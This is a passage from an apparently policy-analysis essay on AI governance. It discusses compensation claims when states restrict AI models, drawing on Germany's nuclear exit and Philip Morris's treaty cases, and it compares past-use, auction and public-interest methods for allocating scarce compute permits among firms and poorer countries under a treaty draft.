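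Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power is the closest precedent, because it closed a lawful industry for safety reasons. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government set closing dates for all German reactors. The Swedish company Vattenfall brought an investment claim for more than €4 billion. In 2016, Germany's Constitutional Court found that the law was mostly valid and was not an expropriation, but required compensation for some losses. This was partly because the government had extended the reactors' lives a few months before the accident and companies had invested in response. In 2021, Germany agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion to Vattenfall. A government that urges companies to build data centres today could similarly strengthen their later claims for compensation.

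Other claims have failed. The tobacco company Philip Morris sued Uruguay over its cigarette-packaging rules and lost in 2016 because the tribunal accepted them as a reasonable public-health measure. Its case against Australia failed because it had moved its investment to a Hong Kong subsidiary when the dispute was already foreseeable. An AI company that restructured now, with governments openly discussing limits, might face the same objection.

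Even a claim that fails can be expensive to defend, and a poor country may give way before the case ends. An AI treaty could prevent most such claims between its members by stating that the measures it requires do not breach their investment treaties. Companies from countries outside the agreement could still sue.

### Who gets scarce licences

Licences become scarce only if states limit a total, such as the number of new chips each year or the number of large training runs. Regulators have shared out scarce permits in three main ways.

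The simplest way to share out licences is to base each firm's share on its past use, as the United States did with its ozone allowances. This would favour today's largest AI companies, and a new firm would have to buy licences from them. It would also reduce their opposition, because a free licence is a form of compensation. Such compensation can be generous. In the European Union's carbon market, power companies at first received most of their permits free, yet charged customers as if they had paid for them. Since 2013, most have had to buy their permits at auction.

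An auction would make firms pay the public for their permits. Start-ups with good ideas could compete if investors backed them, but a company with a very large income could outbid them. Governments can reserve some permits for newcomers. When Britain auctioned five mobile-phone licences in 2000, it kept one for a company that was not already in the market, and still raised £22.5 billion. Revenue on that scale might lead a finance ministry to press for a looser limit so that it could sell more permits. The firm willing to pay most for a large training run may also be the one with the most ambitious plans for it, so every bidder would first have to pass the safety checks.

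The third method is a public-interest test, in which officials compare applications and choose the most useful or the safest. Hospitals, universities and public laboratories would do better here than at an auction. But the method is slow, and it gives officials wide discretion, which increases the danger of regulatory capture. American regulators once awarded mobile-phone licences this way. The hearings took so long that the regulators switched to lotteries in the 1980s. Some winners had no interest in running a network and sold their licences for millions of dollars.

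| Method | Who gains most | Public revenue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | Existing large firms | None | Newcomers have to buy from their rivals |
| Auction | Firms with the most money, and taxpayers | High | Governments may want to sell more permits |
| Public-interest test | Public bodies and skilled applicants | Low | Slow and open to influence |

The MIRI draft does not specify an allocation method, but its limit on chip production is meant to allow the replacement of ageing chips and a modest expansion for approved uses. If states shared out new chips according to how many old ones each owner had to replace, the allocation would in practice follow past use. A fairer mixture could give existing firms enough free permits to replace worn-out chips for a few years, set some aside for research and public services, and auction the rest.

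### What poorer states would receive

The choice matters even more between countries. Suppose a treaty allowed one million H100-equivalents of new chips a year. If it shared them out according to where computing clusters are now, the United States would get about 750,000, China about 150,000 and the rest of the world 100,000, based on the figures Gomes cites. If it shared them out by population, the United States would get about 40,000, China about 170,000 and everyone else about 790,000.

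Many poorer countries could not afford to buy and run their share of the chips, but they could sell the permits. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, the United States would have to pay about $3.5 billion a year to get back to 750,000 permits, which is small compared with what American companies spend on data centres. But the US government is unlikely to accept a rule that makes American companies pay other countries for chips those companies design. A more realistic plan would base most of the allocation on past use and put part of any auction revenue into a fund for poorer members.

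States could also share access instead of money. Under a 2011 World Health Organization framework, flu vaccine makers that receive virus samples can agree in advance to set aside part of their output for poorer countries in a pandemic. Licensed AI companies could likewise set aside computing time for these countries or offer them cheap access to models. This would be quick to arrange, but it would not give poorer countries the independence Gomes wants.

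The MIRI draft would spare poorer states the cost of the system, because the members of the Executive Council pay its regular budget. But it would give those states little power over the system, because other members can suggest amendments but only the Council can adopt them. A promise of chips or access would therefore be worth more if changing it also required the consent of the countries that benefit.

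### What would settle the dispute

A court ruling on whether model weights are property would help most. In the United States, a developer could ask the Court of Federal Claims, which hears compensation claims against the government, to decide whether an order to close or delete a model was a taking. Anthropic could in theory bring such a claim over the restrictions of June 2026, because the time limit is six years. It would probably lose, because it kept its weights and missed only a few weeks of sales, but the judges might say whether they regard weights as property. In Britain, the equivalent would be a bankruptcy case in which creditors and former employees disputed who could use the company's model.

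States could write a compensation clause into a draft treaty rather than wait for the courts. The clause would set out which losses members will pay for, who provides the money and how to value a model that nobody may sell. It would also need a cut-off date, and developers would get no payment for models they began training after it. Without that date, a company could train a model that the agreement would forbid in the last months before it took effect, then claim public money for deleting it.
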